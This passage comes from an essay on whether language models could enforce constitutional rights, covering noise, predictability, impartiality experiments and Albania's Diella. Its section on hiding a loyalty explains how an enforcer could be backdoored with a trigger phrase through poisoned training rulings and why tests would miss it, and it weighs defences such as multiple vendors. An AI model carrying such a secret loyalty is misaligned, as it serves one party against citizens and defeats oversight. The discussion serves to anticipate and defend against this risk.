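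| Machine | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 + 0 = 0.0225 |

The machine's error is about half the judges', and it gives every suspect like this one the same estimate. But suppose the law allows detention only if the chance of absconding is above 0.40, so this suspect should go free. If the judges' estimates follow a bell curve, about 40% of judges will wrongly detain him, while the machine will do so in every court. The formula measures the size of errors in an estimate, but a small error that puts the estimate on the wrong side of the legal threshold deprives a person of as much liberty as a large one.

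The comparison also assumes that judges sit alone. If two judges average their estimates and their mistakes are independent, the noise term halves to 0.0200 and the total is 0.0225, the same as the machine's. A panel of three lowers the total to about 0.0158. This supports Aristotle's point about many pairs of eyes. Running the machine three times would not produce the same benefit, because it would repeat the same mistake.

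Nobody can do this calculation for the assembly ban, because the formula measures mistakes from a true value and the charter doesn't contain a true distance. Noise is still measurable by comparing answers with one another, so an enforcer could prove that it was consistent about assemblies even if nobody could show that it was right.

### Whether a language model is free of noise

Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, claims that algorithms eliminate noise. In a passage that Tasioulas quotes, he explains that an asylum algorithm would give the same answer in January as in June, whatever happened to the previous five applicants. He is more measured in *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), an interview with The Regulatory Review, where he recommends cost-benefit tests to find out where algorithms are worth using.

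The claim suits the programs he mostly had in mind, which make statistical predictions. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes one that outperformed bail judges. If the strictest judges had been strict only with the riskiest defendants, they could have prevented as much crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people. A program of this kind computes a score from a fixed list of facts about a defendant, so two defendants with the same facts get the same score.

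An LLM, by contrast, estimates how likely each possible next word is. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats. The input is also ordinary prose, and descriptions of two similar cases almost never use identical wording. An LLM could therefore give different answers when someone asks the same question twice or rewords the same case, and two LLMs could disagree.

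Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, provided a good test of the first possibility. One of his 2024 insurance cases raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and wrote in a separate opinion that both answers suggested it might. In March 2025, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman repeated his question ten times each on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 for their paper *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice, while Gemini leaned towards no all ten times. The pattern held when they gave both models the same randomness setting.

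So neither model reversed itself, and occasion noise looks small. The two models gave opposite answers, like two consistent judges with opposing views. But there were only ten runs, and ten answers in a row on the same side are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that would switch sides in up to a quarter of runs.

Newsom had also noticed the problem of repetition. In a later case, he asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means. The wording varied, but the answers consistently required some tangible force, and he took this agreement as a reason for confidence. Nielsen and colleagues object that consistency among models does not make an answer correct.

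The results of rewording are worse. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that generative interpretation, the practice of asking LLMs what a legal text means, has a reliability gap: its supporters have not shown that the answers stay the same when irrelevant details change. They tested the method on a case that its most careful supporters had used to demonstrate it. A prenuptial agreement measured the length of a marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted.

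The researchers looked directly at the probabilities the model assigned to the words "first" and "second", rather than at its answer. In GPT-3.5, "first" was twice as likely as "second" in the phrase "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" in "the date of the ___ filing". When the researchers posed the case as a multiple-choice question, most versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 favoured option A, even after the contents of A and B were swapped. GPT-4 and GPT-4o appeared less sensitive to the order, but often refused to choose. Their refusal rate varied between about 50% and 80% depending on which spouse was called Mark and which Jennie.

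These tests are small, and none covers a model from 2026. Newer models may well be steadier, which anyone could check by running the same questions again. But the tests do show that an algorithm is not automatically free of noise. Sunstein argues, as Tasioulas quotes him, that identical code gives the same result in identical cases. For an LLM, though, a case described in different words is a different input. Coan and Surden's abortion example shows the same problem on a question of rights, since one extra paragraph reversed the result.

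### What freezing the machine achieves

Engineers can respond by fixing the model version, removing the randomness and requiring everyone to submit cases on a standard form. The enforcer would then be close to the kind of program Sunstein described. Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that fixing these settings would make the results repeatable, but point out that each arbitrary choice makes it harder to claim that the output measures what the words mean. If one phrasing favours the first filing and another favours the second, whoever chooses the phrasing decides the case.

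A country could remove all the noise between its asylum judges by picking one at random and giving that judge every application. Applicants would get equal treatment, but whether the country admitted 5% or 88% of them would depend on the draw. If all the noise on the human bench comes from stable differences between judges, then under the formula a judge picked at random has an expected error of 0.0425, the same as the whole bench. The noise has become bias, and accuracy has not improved. Freezing an LLM does the same thing unless the engineers have evidence that the version and prompt they froze are better than the alternatives.

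This may still be worth doing. It would end the unfairness of treating like cases differently. People could also see a consistent mistake and campaign against it, whereas noise is hard to notice in any single case.

### Predictable to whom, and for how long

An expert could easily predict a frozen enforcer's decisions. Lex Machina, a commercial system that Tasioulas discusses, apparently predicts the outcome of US patent cases better than patent lawyers do. Its data include the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claims. A government adviser with a copy of the frozen enforcer could run a draft of the security act through it before the vote, without needing statistics.

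Among the people bound by the law, a police officer can keep to the 48-hour limit by reading the charter, but the organiser of a march would also need access to the machine to know how it would rule on a ban. The state could provide that access, as it does in Kieffaber's imagined republic. The organiser would then learn how the machine rules on one ban and one march, but not the general rule, so she would have to ask again if the route changed. She would also have to describe the march as the eventual case would describe it, because a different description might get a different answer.

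Both the expert's forecast and the organiser's answer depend on the machine staying the same. In the divorce case, replacing the model reversed the answer. The version of OpenAI's model used in the original demonstration had favoured "second" over "first" by more than 100 to 1. OpenAI then withdrew it and recommended a successor, which favoured "first" by more than 2 to 1 when Grimmelman and colleagues put the same question to it under otherwise identical conditions. In the landscaping case, Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before Newsom's opinion came out. Newsom mentioned the replacement but did not report asking Gemini. Bard's response had been that there was no right or wrong answer, while the Gemini model that Nielsen and colleagues tested a year later leaned towards no every time.

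If a machine enforcer changed in this way, the country's law of assembly would change without anyone amending the charter or the act. A 300-metre ban might be valid on Monday and void on Tuesday, after a cost-cutting update by the vendor. Frequent changes would violate Fuller's principle of constancy. They could also violate prospectivity if the new version were applied to marches that people had planned under the old one.

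Human courts also change the law, both by overruling their own precedents and as new judges bring new opinions. But a court usually does this in a particular case, after hearing argument, in a judgment that lawyers can read soon afterwards. A software update could reverse many rulings that nobody meant to change, and the engineers might not know which ones.

A state could treat updates more like amendments. Before a new version took effect, officials could run it on every past case, publish the rulings that came out differently, and ask whoever has authority to change the law to approve them. The state would need its own copy of the model to do this, since a company can withdraw a version at any time. The state could also refuse all updates, but the machine in the table would then keep detaining people at 0.45 indefinitely.

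### Perfect forecasts of a sealed box

Some legal futurists expect the remaining uncertainty to disappear at a point they call the legal singularity, when software can tell anyone exactly how the law applies to anything they have done or might do. Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, accepts for the sake of argument that this will happen and asks what would be lost. He imagines software so complex that no one can learn what the law requires without running it, or inspect the steps that led to its answer.

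Weber's argument depends on distinguishing two forms of predictability. In the weak form, which he traces to Hobbes, people need to know in advance how the law will treat them so that they can plan their lives. In the strong form, from Locke, predictability is also a check on arbitrary power. People must be able to understand the law, dispute it and demand reasons for it, because otherwise they cannot meaningfully consent to it. Weber agrees that the weak form is valuable, but he objects that the singularity would perfect it while destroying the strong form.

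If an enforcer published its ruling for every possible distance, date and size of crowd, the organisers of a march could plan with complete confidence. The list might show that it would uphold a ban within 310 metres but strike down one within 311. But if nobody could explain why the limit was 310, nobody could argue that it should have been 250. The prince in Adams's letter, whose pleasure had the force of law, could have made his decisions just as predictable by publishing them a year ahead.

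This is a good argument against treating accurate forecasts as proof of the rule of law, but it applies only to some machines. Weber stipulates that his software is inscrutable. A short program that compares a number of hours with 48 is easier to inspect than any judge, and it provides both forms of predictability. A defender could add that a charter enforcer exists to stop arbitrary acts by the legislature, which is what Locke wanted. That is true of the 48-hour limit, but an unexplained 310-metre line for assemblies would replace one arbitrary power with another.

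An LLM falls between these two cases. Its workings are largely opaque, but it can write a judgment with reasons that people can read and dispute. Whether this satisfies the strong form depends on whether those reasons influenced the ruling.

### Matching the rule and being guided by it

The American law professor Eugene Volokh thinks this does not matter. "Rule-following is as rule-following does", he writes. In "Chief Justice Robots" (2019), he proposed a version of the Turing test for judges, as Tasioulas explains. A panel of expert lawyers reads judgments by humans and by a machine. If the machine's judgments persuade the panel at least as well, the machine is good enough in principle to replace the judges. Its reasons have to support the result, but they don't have to explain how the machine actually reached it.

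There are good reasons to accept this. Nobody can inspect a human judge's mind either, and the reasons judges give are not always what produced the decision. Nielsen and colleagues cite an ethnographic study of a Chinese court where judges decided first and then prompted an LLM to justify the outcome. Richard Susskind, a British writer on legal technology, argues that it is a fallacy to assume a machine can do a person's work only by copying how the person does it.

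Tasioulas replies that a decision can conform to a rule without being guided by it. The result may be the one the rule requires even though the rule isn't the reason for it. He gives the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. It may have been right nearly every time, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

An enforcer could do the same with the detention clause. Suppose every detention law in its training data that breached the limit allowed at least 72 hours and came from an interior ministry with a distinctive drafting style. An enforcer that had learned the style would correctly void the 96-hour section, and the panel would find its judgment persuasive. Its record would be perfect until it met a case such as a 60-hour section drafted by the justice ministry, which it might wrongly uphold.

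Guidance affects predictability as well as the quality of the reasons. Tasioulas observes that when existing law guides officials, people can predict decisions by understanding the law. If officials merely conform to the law, people have to rely on patterns in their past behavior. A citizen who has read the charter can foresee what an enforcer guided by it will do with a 60-hour section. She would need to be an expert in the ministry-style enforcer's training data to predict its decision, and she would not know that she needed this expertise.

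Volokh's test has another weakness now that LLMs write fluently. Grimmelman and colleagues describe how the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude entire case files and was willing to accept the resulting opinions because he found them persuasive. They conclude from such experiments that a machine can produce persuasive legal prose without legal reasoning. Coan and Surden's models wrote opinions on both sides of the same question, and a panel shown only one opinion might have approved it whichever side it took.

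A better test would use sets of cases instead of single judgments. Examiners could raise the hours in a detention section from 47 to 49 and change nothing else, then keep the hours fixed and change the drafting style, the minister's name and the order of the arguments. An enforcer that follows the 48-hour limit should change its ruling only when the hours pass 48. The test would quickly expose an enforcer that responds to the ministry's style, although it would not show how the enforcer reaches its rulings. For the assembly clause, the examiners would first have to agree on which changes should matter. They would have to decide, for example, whether last year's broken windows justify another 100 metres.

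## Testing whether it is impartial

Two examiners can disagree about the broken windows while both are fair to everyone in the case, including the marchers and the government. They disagree about the right itself, specifically how much risk a country should accept so that its legislators can hear a crowd. So an enforcer can be impartial between the parties and still take sides on what a right requires.

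Impartiality between the parties means that it makes no difference who is asking. If farmers may march 300 metres from parliament, so may students with the same numbers and the same record, even if the decision-maker dislikes students. Impartiality between views means not favouring one contested understanding of a right over another. Some citizens think free assembly protects the power to confront people in office, so keeping marchers at a distance destroys it. Others think it protects the power to gather and appear on the news, which a distance of 500 metres hardly affects. An enforcer that judged every march by its news coverage would treat farmers and students alike but favour the second view.

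Fairness to the parties depends partly on withholding information about them. A clerk can delete the marchers' names and politics from the file before a machine reads it. This would achieve less with a human judge, who might learn the same details from the newspapers. But no one can remove the machine's view of what the right protects, because the machine needs one to decide whether 500 metres is too far.

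### A war crimes appeal

Researchers test fairness to the parties by changing a fact that should not matter and seeing whether the decisions change. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. The briefs argued one easily understandable point of law. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case, which differed in whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision.

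The judges responded to the defendant's character rather than to the precedent. Textbooks describe judges as doing the opposite, and law professors surveyed expected the precedent to have the stronger effect. The precedent was weak, though, so a judge who gave it little weight was not defying the law.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, his co-author there, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to *AI jako soudce*, a report in the Czech trade publication Computertrends, they gave the model the facts, the legal arguments, the relevant statutes and a summary of earlier decisions, and asked whether it would affirm or reverse. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, the same pattern students had shown in the experiment.

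Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the professional judges, but none worked. They call GPT-4o "a formalist judge, not a human judge". A formalist applies the legal rules and ignores everything else, including whether the result seems fair.

Posner and Saran count 31 judges in the comparison and Spamann and Kloehn count 32, or about eight for each version of the case. With groups that small, the size of the sympathy effect is uncertain. The experiment also used only one case and one way of making a defendant likeable.

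Sympathy for one person can change what a right means for everybody else. Researchers described another set of experiments in a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog. Judges had to decide whether a city jail could strip-search every new inmate. They were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional when the plaintiff was a college student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime, although they knew the ruling would cover all inmates. In another case, judges had to decide whether the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, allowed the use of drug evidence. They were more willing to admit several bags of heroin than two marijuana cigarettes.

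This is closer to a machine enforcer's work than the war crimes appeal is, because a court that reviews a general policy also decides for people it will never see. If the charter's meaning depended on whether the student who brought the case was likeable, that accident would affect everyone else's rights too. An enforcer that really did ignore how likeable the plaintiff was would therefore be an improvement.

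### An accident with a known answer

Not every experiment has found that judges favour the people they like. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the result, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

The legal question was which state's law should govern the accident. Wyoming has a rule, known as *lex loci delicti*, under which the court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers took that to be the state where both parties lived. The correct answers were therefore as follows:

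| Court | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

Each of these four cases came in two versions, one with a sympathetic plaintiff and one with a sympathetic defendant, making eight in all.

Posner and Saran put the same case to GPT-5 in a later paper, *Silicon Formalism*. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a detailed French account of the paper, reports that GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, under both the rule and the standard, while the judges did so in just over half of cases. The judges complied more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. In two of the eight versions, all the judges were right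 too. Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or on the judges, so in this case GPT-5 was no fairer to the parties than the judges were, though it was better at following the law.

Computertrends gives the exact figure for the judges and results for several other models:

| Decision-maker | Legally correct decisions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
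| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Evidently not every language model is formalist, since two of them scored near 50%, no better than chance. But those two may not have been guessing. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case. A judge who always picked the state with the more generous damages would also be right half the time.

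The human judges showed signs of both habits. *Law matters less than we thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports that judges who should have applied the South Dakota standard tended to use the place of the accident instead. It also reports some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. An earlier draft, *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2021), found that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. A judge who wants injured people to recover their full losses may treat likeable and unlikeable plaintiffs alike, and so pass the test of sympathy, while still bringing a view about compensation to the case.

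Klerman and Spamann acknowledge a weakness in the design. Wyoming's doctrine differs from South Dakota's in content as well as form, because Wyoming's favours the place of the accident and South Dakota's favours the parties' home. If judges follow the Wyoming rule more often, they may be responding to its clarity or may prefer the result. Both judge studies were also available before OpenAI released the models that Posner and Saran tested, so the training text may have included the studies, which could have given the models an advantage.

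A bigger limitation for anyone thinking about rights is that a score of 100% requires an agreed correct answer. The researchers assumed that South Dakota's standard pointed to the parties' home state, so in this case it gave one result, much as a rule would. GPT-5 reached that result whoever benefited, which is good evidence about cases like the 96-hour section. The assembly ban has no agreed answer, so a machine that scored 100% on the accident might apply "unreasonably" equally well or might apply somebody's politics to it, and this experiment would not show which.

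### Whether judges should bend

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran doubt that following the law more strictly makes GPT a better judge. They point out that its formalism closely matched that of students who, most people would agree, were not qualified to be judges. They suggest that human judges' ability to depart from a rule that would produce a bad result is a strength, though it looks like a weakness. The accident study still counts such departures as errors, but they add that where the doctrine is a standard, a judge who seems to get the law wrong may be using the freedom the standard allows.

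University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a public lecture in April 2026 in which Posner returned to this. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked. He thinks AI systems have learned the "official story" of law from published opinions, in which judges give formal reasons for decisions they may have reached on other grounds. The systems reproduce that story without the experience and institutional pressures behind the decisions. When a case could go either way, he would rather have a human flip the coin, "so we can argue about it".

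His question about students is harder to answer for some cases than others. Students lack experience of what happens after a ruling, which matters a great deal for the assembly ban, where the decision depends on how crowds and police behave. It hardly matters for a clause that specifies 48 hours, because most people would trust a competent second-year student to recognize that 96 hours is longer.

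The case for bending also looks different when the rule is a right. A judge who stretches the law on damages may help an injured driver at an insurer's expense, but stretching a limit on police power often hurts someone few people would care to defend. Suppose the police want to hold a man suspected of planning a bombing for 60 hours, and a judge allows it because releasing him would feel monstrous. The judge's reasons are humane, but the suspect has lost a protection that the charter promised to everyone. The heroin result suggests that judges are tempted to do this. A formalist machine would be more reliable here, although it would also release him if a snowstorm closed the courthouse and prevented a timely hearing. The people who wrote the charter could have included an exception for snow if they wanted one.

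Engineers have found it difficult to make a machine depart from rules sensibly just by instructing it to. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The cases set a legal rule against what seemed just in the circumstances. People balanced the two, but models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the law.

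Neither asking the models for reasons nor giving them precedents made much difference, although precedent had strongly affected GPT-4o in the war crimes case. The models became somewhat less rigid when the researchers asked them to consider sympathy for a litigant or to predict what a judge would decide. They were still far more rigid than people, and they varied much less from one decision to the next.

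A human judge decides in each case how far to depart from the text of the law for the sake of justice. If models behave as they did in these experiments, whoever writes the instruction makes that choice once, for every case in the country. The same instruction would apply to the suspect and the police, so the machine could be completely fair to both. But people disagree about whether a court should ever depart from the text of a charter, and whoever writes the instruction would be taking a side.

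### Whose view of the right

Instructing a machine to follow the law gives it little guidance when the legal test is the word "unreasonably". The machine must then rely on some view of assembly and security, perhaps one that nobody deliberately chose. For instance, Coan and Surden's one-line originalist prompt also seemed to introduce conservative politics.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues put multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys, including some on abortion, to several LLMs and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The mismatch between the models and the groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some models that companies had tuned with human feedback leaned left. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group did not remove the mismatch.

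Paul Röttger and colleagues dispute what such tests measure. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), they examined a popular online quiz that asks people to agree or disagree with 62 political statements. Most earlier researchers had forced the models to choose one of the quiz's options. Without that pressure, the models answered differently. Their answers also changed when the researchers forced the choice in a different way, made small changes to the wording, or let the models write freely. A reported lean may therefore come from the questionnaire as much as from the model.

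That is a good reason to distrust headlines that call a chatbot left-wing, but it is less reassuring for the designers of a machine enforcer. An enforcer has to uphold the ban or void it, while a chatbot can set out both sides and decline to choose, so a forced choice imitates the enforcer's job fairly well. If its answer depends on how someone forces the choice, the wording of the standard form will again decide some cases. The models in both studies are old, and newer ones may lean differently or answer more steadily. Anyone who proposes a particular model could repeat the tests on it, preferably with disputes about rights instead of a general political quiz.

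Measuring a lean also requires a midpoint, and people who disagree about rights will disagree about where it is. Many studies use human answers as the reference. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases of rape and violence with those of 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, but somebody who thinks judges are generally too lenient or too harsh would count a model that matched that average as biased.

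The same difficulty arises when ordinary people's judgments are the benchmark. *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (Duke Today, 2026) describes a study that compared chatbots' judgments of reasonableness with people's, and calls the chatbots close but not perfect. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) finds that LLMs' legal interpretations are unstable and out of step with human judgments. Agreement with people is useful evidence that a model understands how they use a word. But a charter protects assembly partly because the public may dislike noisy marches, and if it does, a model that agreed with the public perfectly would be lenient towards bans on them.

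### Ways of not taking sides

If a designer tried to avoid choosing a view by having the machine uphold any law that some defensible reading of the charter permits, the machine would still favour people who think legislatures should settle the scope of rights. The assembly clause would stop only bans that nobody could defend, so the ban at 500 metres would probably survive.

Another approach would be to run the case under several views of assembly and go with the majority result. Suppose the ban is upheld under three views that put public order first and struck down under two that put confrontation with legislators first. The ban stands by three to two. If the designers replace one of the public-order views with another that puts confrontation first, the ban falls. The result still depends on which views the designers include.

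Human courts have this problem as well. In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode on law professor Courtney Cox's forthcoming article *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Frazier and Cox (2026) discuss what they call normative uncertainty, when judges are unsure what they ought to do but still have to rule. On a bench of nine, judges can at least disagree, and the public can see from a dissent that another answer was possible. A machine could write a dissent too, if its designers asked for one. Otherwise, a single model would give the whole country one view of assembly, in the same confident prose it uses for the 48-hour limit.

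### Swapping the parties, then the view

Examiners could use the method from the judge experiments to test whether the machine treats the parties fairly under both sections of the security act. For detention, they would give it the same file three times, changing only whether the detainee is a shoplifter, a student protester or a suspected bomber. The machine should strike down the 96-hour section every time. The war crimes and accident results suggest that a current model would do well on this test, and the strip-search experiment suggests that some judges would do worse.

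Rival views about how long the police need to question a suspect don't affect that result, because the charter has already settled the matter. They could still matter in a borderline case, such as an act that allowed 50 hours from the moment of arrest. There, one reading of the clause favours the suspect's liberty and the other gives the police more time.

For the assembly ban, examiners would change the marchers from farmers to students, or from nationalists to environmentalists, and then change which party holds the 58 seats. If the ruling changed, the machine would be partial in the ordinary sense, and engineers would have a fault to correct. If the ruling stayed the same, the examiners could keep the marchers fixed and change the machine's instruction. One version would describe assembly as a right to be heard by those in power, and the other as a right to gather in public. If the ruling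 changed with the instruction, the machine would not be malfunctioning. It would still keep farmers and students the same distance from parliament, but that distance would depend on which instruction the designers had chosen.

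## Looking for interests: the machine's own and its makers'

A designer might instruct the machine to treat assembly as a right to gather in public because she thinks this is the best account of the right, or because the government that pays her wants a quieter public square. The instruction would be the same in both cases, and the machine would treat farmers and students alike. But in the second case someone would have shaped the enforcer for their own benefit, which is what Harrington meant by an empire of men.

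### The argument from disinterest

Constitutions divide power largely because people who hold it want things for themselves. Aristotle thought a physician safer than a magistrate because a physician has no motive to cheat his patients. Many modern constitutions protect judges' tenure so that ministers can't threaten their jobs, and protect their salaries so that legislatures can't punish them through their pay. Judges are also expected to stand aside from cases that involve their relatives or investments.

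A machine enforcer seems to need none of these precautions, because it has no career, family, party or money. Its defenders conclude that this removes a main reason to distrust an unelected enforcer. Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, made the argument in a January 2026 interview, which Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes in Greek. He said that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and isn't afraid of reprisals. He called Albania a country of cousins, where people find it hard to deal with one another completely fairly.

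The legislators who voted for the security act benefit from it themselves, because keeping crowds 500 metres away spares them the noise. A judge has a reason to uphold the ban if she hopes those legislators will promote her, or to strike it down if she plans to stand for the opposition. If her cousin commands the police at parliament, she has a personal reason to care about the windows broken there. A machine has no such reasons, so the argument is a good answer to fears of bribery, ambition and favouritism in whoever decides the case.

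The argument that a machine has nothing to gain from its decisions does not answer the fear of error. The machine that put every suspect's chance of absconding at 0.45 had nothing to gain by detaining them, but it still detained them wrongly. Aristotle's patient wanted a doctor whom his enemies had not bribed, but presumably he also wanted a competent one. The argument also does not help with contested values, because two people with no stake in the outcome can still disagree about how much risk of broken windows a country should accept.

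### The people who build and run it

Even on bribery, the argument covers only the machine. Nobody can offer it money, but they can offer money to the people who control it:

- The body that commissions the machine chooses the vendor and writes the specification. It could, for example, order an enforcer that decides every tie in the legislature's favour.
- The engineers who train it choose the examples it learns from and the instructions it follows.
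- The agency that hosts it controls the computers. A technician there could alter the documents that reach the machine, or change which version answers.
- Whoever issues the updates can change how it will rule next month.

The makers' choices matter even if the makers are not corrupt. Winter's *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* describes what happened when Jon Kleinberg and colleagues gave one bail program several different aims. With the number of people in jail held constant, the program cut missed hearings and re-arrests by up to 24.7% in simulations. When the researchers also required it to release every racial group at the same rate, the cut was 23%. When they then set it to match the crime rate under the judges' decisions while jailing fewer people, it would have jailed 40.8% fewer Black defendants and 44.6% fewer Hispanic defendants.

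These were simulations, but they show that the person who sets the aim decides who goes home. Winter counts this in the program's favour because it makes the trade-offs visible, so voters can argue about them. That is an advantage over a judge's intuition, provided somebody publishes the aim.

A maker may have a commercial reason to keep its machine's method secret. Winter's example is COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that defendants will reoffend. More than 20 US jurisdictions use it for bail and sentencing decisions, yet its method is a trade secret. The company's interest in keeping the method from competitors conflicts with a defendant's interest in knowing why she is in jail, even if the company favours no defendant over another.

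### How to hide a loyalty

A maker with worse motives could build an enforcer that served one party while appearing to serve the charter. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn of AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect. They mainly worry about future systems that outperform humans at most things and could help a small group seize a state. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, summarises one kind of coup, in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. A corrupt rights enforcer would require much less capable AI than a military coup, because the country would already have given the enforcer the power to decide.

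One method is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. An engineer could train the enforcer on thousands of correct rulings, then add a few hundred that uphold any bill containing a certain phrase, such as "having regard to the orderly conduct of business". The interior ministry's drafters could then protect a bill by putting the phrase in its preamble, and the enforcer would still decide everything else fairly.

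The examiners who changed the minister's name and the drafting style in earlier tests would find this loyalty only if they happened to vary the right words. Even if they knew that the trigger was eight words long and drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, they would have 10³² sequences to try. They might do better by inspecting the training data or the model's internal workings, but the vendor might refuse them access.

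A backdoor would be much easier to hide in the assembly clause than in the detention clause. If the enforcer upheld a law allowing 96 hours of detention when the limit is 48, any newspaper could point out the mistake. But some careful lawyers share the reading of "unreasonably" that it would adopt in upholding a 500-metre ban. It could favour the same party twenty times, and every ruling would be defensible. The pattern might show up in statistics, but a government could reply that it had become better at drafting laws.

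Corrupt human officials also tend to acquire property that investigators can trace. A machine enforcer with a hidden loyalty has no property or bank account. Whoever paid for the loyalty may have gained a great deal, but they might have paid an engineer years before the first suspicious ruling, and that engineer may have since left the company.

The report by Davidson and colleagues recommends auditing systems for secret loyalties, sharing frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, and having governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. For a rights enforcer, that could mean three machines from three companies, with a majority deciding each case. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any one company has built in a loyalty to the ruling party. If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least two machines share the loyalty is about 0.7%. But if one state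 agency hosts all three machines, a single official may be able to tamper with all of them, and the calculation no longer applies.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has tested the argument from disinterest in public. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. That September, according to Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025), a presidential decree authorised Rama to create a virtual ministry, and he put Diella in charge of it. Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reports that Rama promised public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". In a recorded speech to parliament, Diella's avatar claimed to have no ambitions or personal interests.

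There is little evidence that Diella has decided anything. Shehu reported in February 2026 that it was still a chatbot, and an IT expert told her there was no public sign of an autonomous decision-maker. In September, the head of the public procurement agency said the tender project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, a report in the Uruguayan newspaper El País.

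The government has continued to expand the plan. In November it unveiled a new model of centralised procurement with a video message from Diella. The script mentions 20,000 interactions a day on the portal and a new task in procurement, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes a speech in which he said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand. This sensible safeguard suggests that he doesn't expect bidders to trust a tender merely because a machine handled it.

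The National Agency for the Information Society, known as AKSHI, developed Diella and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Tirana Times notes that AKSHI is under the prime minister's authority. Diella has no staff or budget of its own, and El País reports that the government never named a person who would be legally responsible for its decisions. The main opposition party has taken the question of legal responsibility to the Constitutional Court.

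In December 2025, a special court placed senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. The allegations include choosing winners in advance and using threats and violence to make competitors withdraw complaints. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) adds that officials allegedly received cash hidden in wine boxes.

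No court has established any of this. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeals court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested. The High Court lifted the house arrest of the agency's former director. In November 2026, she was reporting to the police twice a month and could not leave the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. The suspect tenders did not cover Diella's development, and El País reports no sign that anyone has used the platform for wrongdoing.

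The case shows that using a machine with no corrupt interests of its own is little guarantee against corruption. If the allegations are true, people at the agency that controlled Diella were rigging tenders while the government was advertising it as the cure for rigged tenders. The case does not show that an AI minister is itself corrupt, or even that one exists in more than name. Jakes, in the *New York Times*, asks whether somebody could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption or feed it inaccurate data.

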